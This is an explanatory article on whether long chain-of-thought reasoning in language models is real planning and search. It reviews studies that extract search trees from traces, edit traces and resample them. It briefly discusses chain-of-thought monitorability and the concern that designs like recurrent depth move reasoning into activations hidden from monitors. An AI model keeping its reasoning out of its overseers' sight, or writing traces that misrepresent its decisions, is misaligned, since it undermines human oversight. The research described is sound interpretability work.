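# Whether long chain-of-thought reasoning is genuine planning and search

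## What search would look like in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to thousands of words. The model may propose an approach, work through it, write "Wait" or "Alternatively", and start on another. To a reader, this looks like a person searching for a solution.

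Researchers disagree about whether a reasoning trace is a search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two camps in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. One holds that a system that writes one word at a time cannot do the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. The other cites reasoning models' achievements in competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games. Both camps rely mainly on whether the models' answers are right. Chen and colleagues instead ask whether the trace has the structure of a search, and whether that search determines the decision. The second question is harder to settle, because a text can look just like deliberation without affecting the answer that follows it.

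Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns consequentialist optimisers, systems that choose actions based on the outcomes they predict. A model that really plans in its trace is closer to that description than one that only reproduces the style of planning. Whether the planning is real also affects how much readers can learn about a model's decisions from its traces.

### How a model writes

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce quite different traces.

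Each run passes the text through a stack of layers, which produce numbers called activations. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that even the best current models cannot solve a complex problem in one run, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. A model that has written "8 × 6 = 48" can use the 48 a hundred tokens later without multiplying again.

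The model cannot erase what it has written, so to backtrack it has to write that an approach has failed and start another. The failed attempt stays in the input and can affect everything that comes after. A search could run in the text, over many tokens, or in the activations, while the model computes a single token. It can also combine the two, since later tokens draw on activations from earlier positions as well as on the words written there.

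Newer designs may shift more of the work into the activations. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model improves its performance, but that the model will reveal less of its "thinking" as a result. The technique is recurrent depth, in which a model passes through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether such loops have anything to do with hidden reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

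### How training lengthened the text

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models write such steps without being prompted to. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on the trace. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the top high-school mathematics students in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

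OpenAI also reported 93% for o1 when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. This is clearly search, but a program outside the model carries it out. The dispute about traces concerns what happens within a single attempt.

OpenAI published neither o1's traces nor its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released both for a comparable model in January 2025, and most of what outsiders know about this kind of training comes from that release. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. An automatic check compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and rewarded correct results. A second reward, equal in weight, went to outputs that kept the reasoning between the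 required tags, but neither reward assessed the content of the reasoning.

The training algorithm then scored each output against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the positive outputs more probable and that of the negative ones less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model. Because the score applies to the whole output, a pointless detour in a successful trace is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The reward alone therefore cannot establish what the text is for.

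Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily longer. Both accuracy and length jumped at about step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum output length. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. DeepSeek-AI's paper gives an example in which the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the first line. The paper presents this as a strategy the model developed without instruction. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the method as automated trial and error, and notes that the team reduced its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review.

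Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1, the model that the public used, on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style, because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's human-like patterns may owe a good deal to these examples. A "Hmm" in an R1 trace is weak evidence of anything, since the developers chose examples that sounded like that.

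### Why outsiders mostly read summaries

In 2024, OpenAI decided to show users a summary of o1's reasoning traces instead of the raw text. It argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, without training to make it polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

The other large American developers now do much the same. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that what users see is "never the raw chain of thought". They see a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic's newer models omit even that unless the programmer asks for it. Anthropic says it summarizes to prevent misuse. Google's guide to its Gemini models says that the model generates full thoughts and the customer receives summaries. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the hidden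 text runs from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

Preventing copying is a large part of the motive for protecting exact traces. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats the protection of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's experiment, student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries in coding and defensive security work. The exact traces therefore contain something useful that the summaries lose, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is the substance of the steps or only their form.

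A summary of a trace is poor evidence of search because it tends to drop the intermediate steps, including the failed attempts that a test of search needs. Chen and colleagues had 27 models play a board game against each other but could analyse the traces of only the 14 whose complete text was available. Most published tests are likewise restricted to open models. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accepted that poor results from smaller open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

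### The parts of a search

Search means generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to choose which to keep, extend or drop. It needs states, which are the positions the problem can be in, and moves that lead from one state to another. It also needs a way to evaluate how good a state is and a rule for what to try next. Finally, the choice must depend on the evaluations, so different evaluations should have led to a different choice. Of these requirements, the last is the easiest for a trace to appear to meet without meeting it.

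Planning is search over sequences of actions, judged by the states they are predicted to lead to. Researchers usually draw it as a tree, with the present state at the root and a branch for each move. Breadth is the number of first moves considered, and depth is the number of steps ahead that the search follows them. Good news deep in the tree is useful only if it reaches the root, and the name for this is value backup. For a puzzle with one player the rule is short:

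V(s) = h(s) if the search stops at state s; otherwise V(s) = the largest V among the states that follow s

Here h is the direct evaluation of a state, and V is its value after the search has looked further ahead. A myopic choice uses only h one step ahead. A trace can contain long chains of future moves and still end in a myopic choice if the model doesn't use them to choose.

### One Countdown puzzle

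In the number game Countdown a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose it for their experiments because the space of possible moves is small enough to analyse and success depends more on problem-solving than on knowing mathematics. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, each to be used once, and the target 24. An invented trace might contain these sentences:

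| Sentence | Part it would play in a search |
|---|---|
| "I have 3, 5, 6 and 8, and I need 24." | The starting state and the goal |
| "Try 8 + 6 = 14." | A first move, leading to the state 14, 3, 5 |
| "14 + 5 = 19, and 19 + 3 = 22." | Two more moves, to depth three |
| "22 is too small." | An evaluation |
| "Wait, back to the start. A small number to divide by might help: 5 − 3 = 2." | Backtracking, a rule for what to try next, and a new first move |
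| "8 × 6 = 48, and 48 / 2 = 24." | Two more moves and a successful evaluation |
| "So the answer is 8 × 6 / (5 − 3)." | The choice |

The search here has a breadth of two and a depth of three. The puzzle also shows what value backup does. After one move, 14 is nearer to 24 than 2 is, so a player who went by nearness would prefer 8 + 6. Value backup favors 5 − 3 because it leads to success two steps later.

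The trace doesn't show how the model chose which options to try, though. If subtraction and division count in both orders, each pair of numbers has six possible results, so there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play the puzzle to the end. The trace contains two of them. The model also drops 8 + 6 after a single failure, when there were 108 ways to go on from 14, 3 and 5. None of them gives 24, so the decision was correct, but the trace doesn't establish that. Something narrowed the options before the model started writing. It may have been an evaluation in the activations, a memory of similar puzzles, or luck.

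The same sentences could also appear without any search. If the activations already favour 8 × 6 / (5 − 3) when the model writes its first line, the answer would be the same without the sum that comes to 22. It is also quite possible that the training data contained this set of numbers, since 24 is the target in a popular card game. The model could then recall the solution, and the text before it would at most have helped with the recall. "Wait" might appear simply because traces tend to have a "Wait" at about that point.

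Some passages in R1's traces raise such suspicions. Marjanović and colleagues print one about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model soon reaches the right total, 3. It then writes "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively", each time rereading "half that much" and getting 3 again. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. Some checking is sensible, but the later checks test nothing new.

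In another of their examples, the model has to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The trace reaches the correct answer, 720, within its first cycle of reasoning. A second approach then gives 240, and by the twentieth cycle a third total, 480, has appeared. The trace contains real, differing candidates but no evaluation good enough to choose between them. The question "which is correct?" comes up more than once, and the model goes back over the same approaches.

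A model can also search without using the words that usually signal it. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown with reinforcement learning. Earlier in training it wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on any of them. A reader who counted phrases of doubt would have concluded that the model was searching less. But it still stopped at the right combination, so it was still doing some evaluation that it didn't write out.

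### Four readings

Researchers explain the link between trace and answer in roughly four ways.

On one reading, the model searches in the text itself. The moves and evaluations it writes down produce the answer, and a reader can follow the decision there. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes something like this view in Quanta Magazine, where he describes the model that solved a famous open problem in geometry in 2026 as "reasoning like a human would".

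Another possibility is that the model searches in its activations, comparing candidates while it computes its tokens. It may then write about the search late, leave out options or tidy up the order, so the trace gives some idea of the search but not a reliable record of it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, offers a sceptical account, calling the process "approximate retrieval". On this view, the trace makes a suitable answer more likely to come up without deriving it, and may do so even if its steps are false.

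The last possibility is that the text is a learned style. In that case, the model writes phrases of doubt and discovery because its training examples contained them, or because they happened to appear in traces that earned a reward, and it would have given the same answer without them.

Different readings may fit the same model on different tasks, and can even fit different parts of one trace. R1 could plausibly answer the question about the robe without a trace, so the doubts it expresses there seem stylistic, but in a long calculation it may depend on the intermediate results it has written down. A finding from one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence about a model in general until someone repeats it on other kinds.

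Researchers have five main ways to tell the readings apart. They rebuild the tree of moves from the text, edit the text, check whether each "Wait" marks a real change of direction, compare models before and after training, and set larger or less familiar problems. A single result rarely decides the matter. If the model still answers 8 × 6 / (5 − 3) after an experimenter deletes the line that ended in 22, that line may not have contributed to the answer, but a genuine search can also reach the same answer without one of its dead ends. Altering an evaluation is more informative. If the experimenter changes the 22 to a false 24, a search that runs in the text should stop there, or at least go back and check the sum.

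| Test | The text is the search | The search is in the activations | The text prompts retrieval | The text is a learned style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: rebuild the moves and evaluations from the text | The choice follows from the written evaluations, including those deep in the tree | The tree has gaps, and the choice is often better than the written evaluations would justify | The moves suit the topic, but their evaluations predict the choice poorly | The tree has much the same shape whatever the problem needs |
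| Edits: cut, delete or alter parts of the text | A changed evaluation changes the answer, and an early cut loses it | The answer often survives, and the model can give it before the text reaches it | The answer survives false or irrelevant steps, but suffers when the helpful text goes | The answer survives almost any edit |
| Change of mind: track the likely answer through the trace | It shifts where the text rejects one line and takes up another | It shifts before the text does, or where the text gives no sign | It shifts when a useful cue appears, whether or not a line has failed | It stays the same through each "Wait" |
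| Training: compare the model before and after | Backtracking and checking grow, and gains in accuracy depend on them | Accuracy can grow while the text becomes shorter or less explicit | Answers already within the model's reach become more frequent | The phrases spread whether or not accuracy improves |
| Harder problems: raise the size or change the setting | Traces lengthen with the number of options, and accuracy holds until space or reliability runs out | Accuracy falls once the problem outgrows what the activations can handle, even if the trace lengthens | Accuracy falls with distance from the training examples, even at the same size | Length and doubt follow the wording of the problem more than its difficulty |

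## Rebuilding the search tree from the text

A reader can sort a short Countdown trace into moves and evaluations by hand. Real traces are much longer and often return to an earlier idea without any signal, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to sort them. They choose a game whose positions a program can check. The judge lists every move considered in the trace and places each one under the move it would follow. People do the same for a sample of traces to measure the judge's errors. The researchers then measure the breadth and depth of the trees and fit mathematical rules to predict the chosen move from the tree. If the best rule doesn't use part of the tree, that part probably had little to do with the decision.

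Chen and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to complete a line of four wins. Psychologists had already modelled how people plan in this game. The game is also probably much rarer in training data than chess or Go, which makes it harder for a language model to rely on remembered games.

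Each of the 27 models played four games against every other, for a total of 1,404 games. The 14 models with complete traces produced 9,696 traces. The judge, GPT-5, turned each trace into a nested list of moves. For example, a trace that reads "If I play (2,4), they can block at (1,3) or (2,2). Or I could play (0,3)" becomes a tree with two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3), and two replies under (2,4). The judge was instructed to include only moves mentioned in the trace.

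This takes some judgement, because a trace also names squares when it merely describes the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator found 6.3 moves. To check the judge, the annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. Chen and colleagues compared the trees with this measure:

similarity = 1 − (insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

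The average was 0.956. The judge's tree matched the human one exactly in 75% of traces, and its maximum depth matched in 98.6%. Errors were more common deeper in the tree, but the judge added moves there about as often as it missed them. It found 158 moves at depth three or beyond, compared with the annotator's 164, so it didn't make the trees look much shallower than they were.

### Breadth, depth and winning

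The models' trees had an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. This average ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. A typical trace named several possible moves and, for some of them, a reply by the opponent.

Models with larger trees won more often, even within families of related models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's. The most useful comparison is between two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Its weights were the same at both settings, so a difference in training can't explain the result. But higher effort may also have improved other things, such as how carefully the model read the board, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree size.

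Chen and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effects of breadth and depth. Breadth predicted a model's win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), and adding depth did not significantly improve the prediction (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.82). The regression could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

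People appear to look further ahead in the same game. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) put their depth at between 4 and 6 plies and found that it grows with skill. But the two depths are not quite the same quantity. The psychologists couldn't observe a player's search tree, so they inferred it by fitting a search model to the moves people made. Chen and colleagues counted only what the language models wrote, and a model might work out a reply in its activations without writing it down.

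The comparison also depends on which human players are used. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. A model that looks only one step ahead generally captured how these beginners chose their moves, whereas the corresponding model of experienced four-in-a-row players searches to a depth of about five. The language models' depth of 1.78 is therefore close to that of human beginners, who also choose moves by their likely consequences.

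### Predicting the move from the tree

The depth of a search tree doesn't show whether the tree determines the decision. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues compared rules for turning a tree into a choice of move. Every rule starts from h(s), a direct evaluation of a board position s. It adds up features such as how near a player's pieces are to the centre and how many lines of two, three or four the player has, then subtracts the same features for the opponent. A line counts only if it could still become a line of four. Chen and colleagues fitted the feature weights separately for each language model, to best predict the moves that model made.

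The full-tree rule backs values up from the ends of the tree:

V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s

V(s) = the largest V among the states that follow s, if the language model is to move

V(s) = the smallest V among the states that follow s, if the opponent is to move

This rule, which game theorists call minimax, is the value backup from the Countdown puzzle with an opponent added. It takes the smallest value on the opponent's turns because the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the model.

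The myopic rule evaluates the position straight after each first move and ignores everything below:

V(s) = h(s)

A discounted rule lies between the two, where "best next V" means the largest or smallest value, depending on whose turn it is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (best next V)

The weight γ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is myopic, and at 1 it uses the full tree.

A toy tree shows how the rules can favor different moves. Move A scores 5 immediately but only 1 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 3 immediately and 2 after the best reply. The discounted value of A is 5 − 4γ and that of B is 3 − γ, so they are equal when γ is two thirds.

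| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 5 | 3 | A |
| Discounted (γ = 0.44) | 3.24 | 2.56 | A |
| Discounted (γ = 2/3) | 2.33 | 2.33 | Tie |
| Full tree (γ = 1) | 1 | 2 | B |

Language models don't always pick the same move in the same position, so each rule gives every move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. In the toy tree, A has a probability of 88% under the myopic rule and 27% under the full-tree rule.

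One model produced too few usable trees to analyze. For each of the other 13, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. When the rules disagreed and one was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial choices from each rule to test whether their method could identify which rule had produced them. It could for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the least data.

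The trees still helped predict which move a model chose. A fourth rule, which ignored the tree and applied h to every legal move, predicted the choice less well than the myopic rule. Knowing which first moves a trace mentioned helped most for models that considered only a few. Their choice depends heavily on which moves they consider in the first place, and the trace doesn't show how those moves come up. The Countdown trace didn't show how its candidates came up either.

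### Cutting branches out of the trace

A rule can predict a choice without describing what caused it, so Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' traces. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph with its role, the first move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model as its own reasoning and had it answer within 64 tokens, which left almost no room to repeat the analysis. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the decision, because the model could otherwise have copied its answer from them.

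| Text missing from the trace | How often the move changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also the largest branch about a move the model didn't choose | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Also the whole branch about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that name only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

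The text about the chosen move clearly mattered, but the longer lines of play below it hardly did. This result agrees with the myopic rule and doesn't depend on the choice of h.

The experiment leaves some room for other explanations. Even with the whole branch removed, the models made the same move on 40% to 68% of turns. They may have settled on it in their activations, or in the opening paragraphs, where they describe the board and look for threats. The experimenters left those paragraphs in place.

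Deleting the branch can also remove nearly every mention of the chosen move. A model that has to answer immediately may pick a move that the remaining text names. A short paragraph could then restore the original choice just by naming the move, whatever evaluation it contained.

A shallow paragraph may also state a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead. The judge would label "So (1,4) is safe" as depth one because it names only a first move, but the model might have written it after following three plies of play in the previous paragraph. Deleting that earlier paragraph can leave the answer unchanged because the conclusion is still in the text. A sharper test would alter the deeper line so that it refuted the move, then let the model write a new conclusion. Experiments that change a trace's content, rather than only shortening it, come closer to this test.

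### How much of the myopia comes from the method

The evaluation h may also be a weak point. Chen and colleagues took its features from the model of human play. If these features make h inaccurate for positions several moves ahead, backing up its values would spread the errors. The full-tree rule would then predict badly even for a language model that used its deep lines well.

They tested this with a more neutral evaluation, which counts each player's pieces in every possible line of four squares. The myopic rule again fit better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but γ was no longer near zero for all of them. It was 0 for ten models, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort. In the toy tree, a γ of 0.44 lowers the probability of choosing A from 88% to 66%. Deeper moves may therefore have had a minor influence for a few models,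 and the claim that they have none depends partly on how the experimenter scores a position.

The full-tree rule can also misjudge moves when a trace explores some more deeply than others. Suppose a trace follows move A as far as the opponent's reply and mentions move B only in passing. The rule then scores A after the opponent has improved their position, but scores B before any reply. If models write most about the moves they end up playing, the rule will tend to underrate those moves, even when considering the reply influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues weight the threats of the player about to move differently from the other player's, which may correct some of this bias but not necessarily all.

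The term "myopic" also overstates the weakness of looking one step ahead, because the evaluation of that step can account for later moves. An evaluation that counts the opponent's open line of three in effect detects a loss on the next turn. In the fitted rules, the models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more games.

A model may even be right to ignore its deeper lines. If it often loses track of the board after three imagined moves, its evaluation of the resulting position is unreliable. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, but also suggest that the network may be unable to pass values back through a long text, or may have learned to react to striking threats without passing values back at all. If the cause is unreliability, better board tracking might be enough for the deeper lines to influence the model's choice of move, whereas a network that can't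 pass values back would need a different remedy.

The result is strong evidence about one game and 13 models with readable traces, none of them a current closed frontier model. Four-in-a-row rewards quick recognition of threats, which suits a one-step rule. A long proof or a large programming task may depend much more on intermediate results, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their finding applies to such tasks.

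### Wandering and systematic search

A model could back up values perfectly and still fail because its tree leaves out the branch with the solution. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets out three criteria for systematic exploration: validity (every step follows the rules of the problem), effectiveness (the exploration reaches at least one solution) and necessity (every state visited helps to find a solution or rule out an alternative).

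Many traces break these criteria. In one of the paper's examples, a model trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8 keeps returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it finds 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model alternates between two attempts at the same puzzle 90 times and runs out of tokens without an answer. Other traces use a number twice, go back to the wrong branch, or list only some of the possibilities.

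Lu and colleagues argue that such lapses matter little on small problems and a great deal on large ones. They imagine a tree in which every decision has two options and solutions lie at depth d. A systematic searcher with enough time always finds one. A wanderer overlooks an option with some fixed probability, and so keeps the right option in view with probability q at each decision. If there are m solutions, its chance of finding at least one is:

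P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The exponent is d − 1, so in a tree of depth 11 the wanderer has ten chances to go wrong. With one solution and q = 0.9, it succeeds 35% of the time after ten such steps and 0.5% of the time after fifty. With ten solutions, it succeeds almost 99% of the time at ten steps but only 5% at fifty. A benchmark of short problems with many solutions would therefore make it look nearly perfect.

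The arithmetic is right, but it applies only as far as its assumptions hold. The formula treats lapses as independent and permanent, while a lapse in a real trace can be corrected later. It also treats the routes to different solutions as independent, although routes in a tree often share branches. The result is also very sensitive to q. When q is 0.99 per step, the chance of reaching a single solution fifty steps away is 61%, so a modest gain in reliability can let a model solve problems that need many more steps.

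Leaving out branches can also be the right choice. A strong chess program ignores most legal moves because it evaluates them as poor, and dropping 8 + 6 early in the Countdown puzzle was right too. Omissions should be judged by how well they are chosen, but the formula assumes that they are random.

Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. Every ordering is a solution, and the model has to find them all. As the number of orderings grew, the share that the models found eventually fell for all six, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it fell sooner for smaller models. This shows that the models of early 2025 were poor at exhaustive listing. It is weaker evidence about tasks where one good solution is enough, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

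The criteria can't distinguish search from memory. A model that recalls 8 × 6 / (5 − 3) and writes out the three steps meets every criterion for systematic exploration, since each step is legal, the last one reaches 24 and none is wasted. The criteria are useful for finding faults in a search once there is some other reason to think the model is searching.

### Trees from other kinds of problem

Mathematics has no fixed list of legal moves, so the judge has to decide what counts as a step. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with two layers. The first is a tree of partial solutions, and the second records the order in which the trace visits them and labels each jump as calculation, verification or backtracking. The second layer keeps information that a plain tree loses. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12 and the target 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta both went straight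 to (3 − 11/11) × 12, but only Grok then checked it. DeepSeek-R1 tried other routes and backtracked before it reached the same expression.

Extraction is harder here than in a board game. On 82 traces from this number game, the judge's trees had an average similarity of 0.94 to the correct ones. But a language model wrote those traces to fit trees the researchers had already prepared, so they were probably tidier than natural ones. On natural traces from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, human inspectors accepted about 80% of the judge's first attempts.

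Zeng and colleagues used the method to compare two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models solved more puzzles in the number game because they made more attempts and more varied ones, though each attempt within a trace was only about as likely to succeed as one by the ordinary models. This looks like Chen and colleagues' finding about breadth in another setting. Extra attempts help because the model can check each one with easy arithmetic, so each is another chance to solve the puzzle. This is real search by the definition used here, because the evaluation determines when the model stops.

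The pattern doesn't hold on MATH-500, where a problem usually has one or two workable routes. There, correct answers depended almost entirely on how often an attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts hardly mattered. The effects of reinforcement learning differed in the same way. A small model trained on the number game came to make longer jumps between attempts, while another trained on mathematics made shorter jumps and succeeded more often per attempt.

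The shape of a trace can help to pick out good answers without an answer key. Zeng and colleagues had two models each write three traces per number puzzle and kept the trace with the longest jumps between attempts. Compared with a majority vote among the three, this raised accuracy from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B and from 77% to 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

But models can also copy the structure without reliably becoming more accurate. When Zeng and colleagues put examples of R1's traces into the prompts of two ordinary models, the models' mix of calculating, checking and backtracking moved steadily closer to R1's with each added example. How they divided up the problems showed no clear trend, and their accuracy on MATH-500 did not reliably improve. Models can therefore easily pick up checking and backtracking as habits of writing, so finding many of these steps in a tree doesn't show that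 the model needed them.

Other extraction methods look for signs of failure in the structure of a trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measures the share of steps that belong to failed attempts. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) reports that tree structure helps predict whether an answer is right, and links some failures to excessive branching. These correlations are hard to interpret because a difficult problem can cause both the branching and the wrong answer.

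The largest study of this kind shows how much the interpretation can depend on the problems. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 192,212 traces, about 170,000 from 16 text models, and compared them with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. An earlier version, described in The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, had only 54 human traces, so the comparison with people is much firmer in the later one. A judge marked where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking a step or backtracking. Li and colleagues then linked these elements in a graph that recorded which ones followed or contained others.

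On algorithmic problems, which have a definite procedure, backtracking was associated with failure. On a separate set of 30 everyday problems that people also solved, correct model traces contained more backtracking than incorrect ones. The amount of backtracking therefore doesn't show whether a search is going well. A lack of checking was a better sign of failure on those 30 problems. In traces that led to wrong answers, the share of reasoning devoted to verifying steps was 71% lower, and the share devoted to judging overall progress was 44% lower.

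A model's reasoning trace can stay orderly even after the reasoning has failed. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, logical coherence was 0.79 points lower in human traces when the answer was wrong, but only 0.18 points lower in model traces. A search tree that a judge extracts from a model's trace may also look orderly in such cases. Li and colleagues' graphs show which activities follow one another but not which options the model compared, so they can't show whether an evaluation affected the model's choice.

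Evidence on the newest closed models is thin. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a median of 27 nodes in GPT-6 Astra's trees and 96 in Claude Opus 4.8's on competition mathematics, although the trees were about equally deep. They caution that the text they analysed may not be the models' real reasoning. If the difference is real, Astra may reject poor options in its activations before it writes anything, or it may recognise a good approach and need to search less. These explanations would be hard to tell apart from the text, because both would produce similar trees.

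## Changing the text to see whether the answer depends on it

Similar traces can come from different processes, so researchers also change the text and see what happens to the answer. They can remove steps, insert false ones, or have the model continue from an earlier sentence. They can also train a model on traces with the wrong content and test whether it still learns to solve problems.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
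|---|---|---|
| Delete steps, then ask for the answer | Whether the remaining text is enough for the answer | Whether the deleted steps helped the model to write the remaining ones |
| Corrupt a step, then let the model continue | Whether the model adopts, ignores or corrects the false step | Whether it recovers by checking that step or by solving the problem again |
| Force an answer partway through | What the model would answer with the text so far | What the text so far would have led it to write next |
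| Resample from a sentence | How the sentence changes the later reasoning and the answer | Why the model wrote that sentence |
| Train on traces with the wrong content | Whether a model needs meaningful traces to learn a task | Whether models with a different training use the meaning of theirs |

### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find the sentences that steer a trace. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller open model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. For each of these, they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

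To measure the importance of a sentence S, they kept everything before it and had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times. Each of these continuations, called rollouts, begins with a new sentence T in the place of S. If T means nearly the same as S, the rollout reveals little about what happens without S, so they dropped it. (They kept T only if its similarity in meaning to S was below the median for their data.) They also had the model continue 100 times with S in place, and compared the final answers:

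importance(S) = D(answers after a different T ‖ answers after S)

D(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all answers a, of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts without S that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with S. Suppose that 40% of rollouts without S end in 19 and 60% in 20, while with S the shares are 90% and 10%. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The importance is 0 if S doesn't change these shares. A sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it to the right answer.

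Bogdan and colleagues also tried the older method of forced answering, in which they interrupted the model at each sentence and made it answer immediately. Calculations changed the answers most under this method. When they used resampling instead, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

The difference arises because forced answering makes the model answer before it can carry out a plan. The sentence "Let me convert the number to decimal" contains no new result, so a model that has to answer right after it will answer much as it would have before. The answer changes only when the calculation appears, even if the model was almost certain to do that calculation once it had written the plan. Resampling lets the model continue from the plan to a final answer, so the plan's measured effect includes the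 effect of the calculation it led to.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first expected 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, and the zero that would pad the first digit to four bits doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

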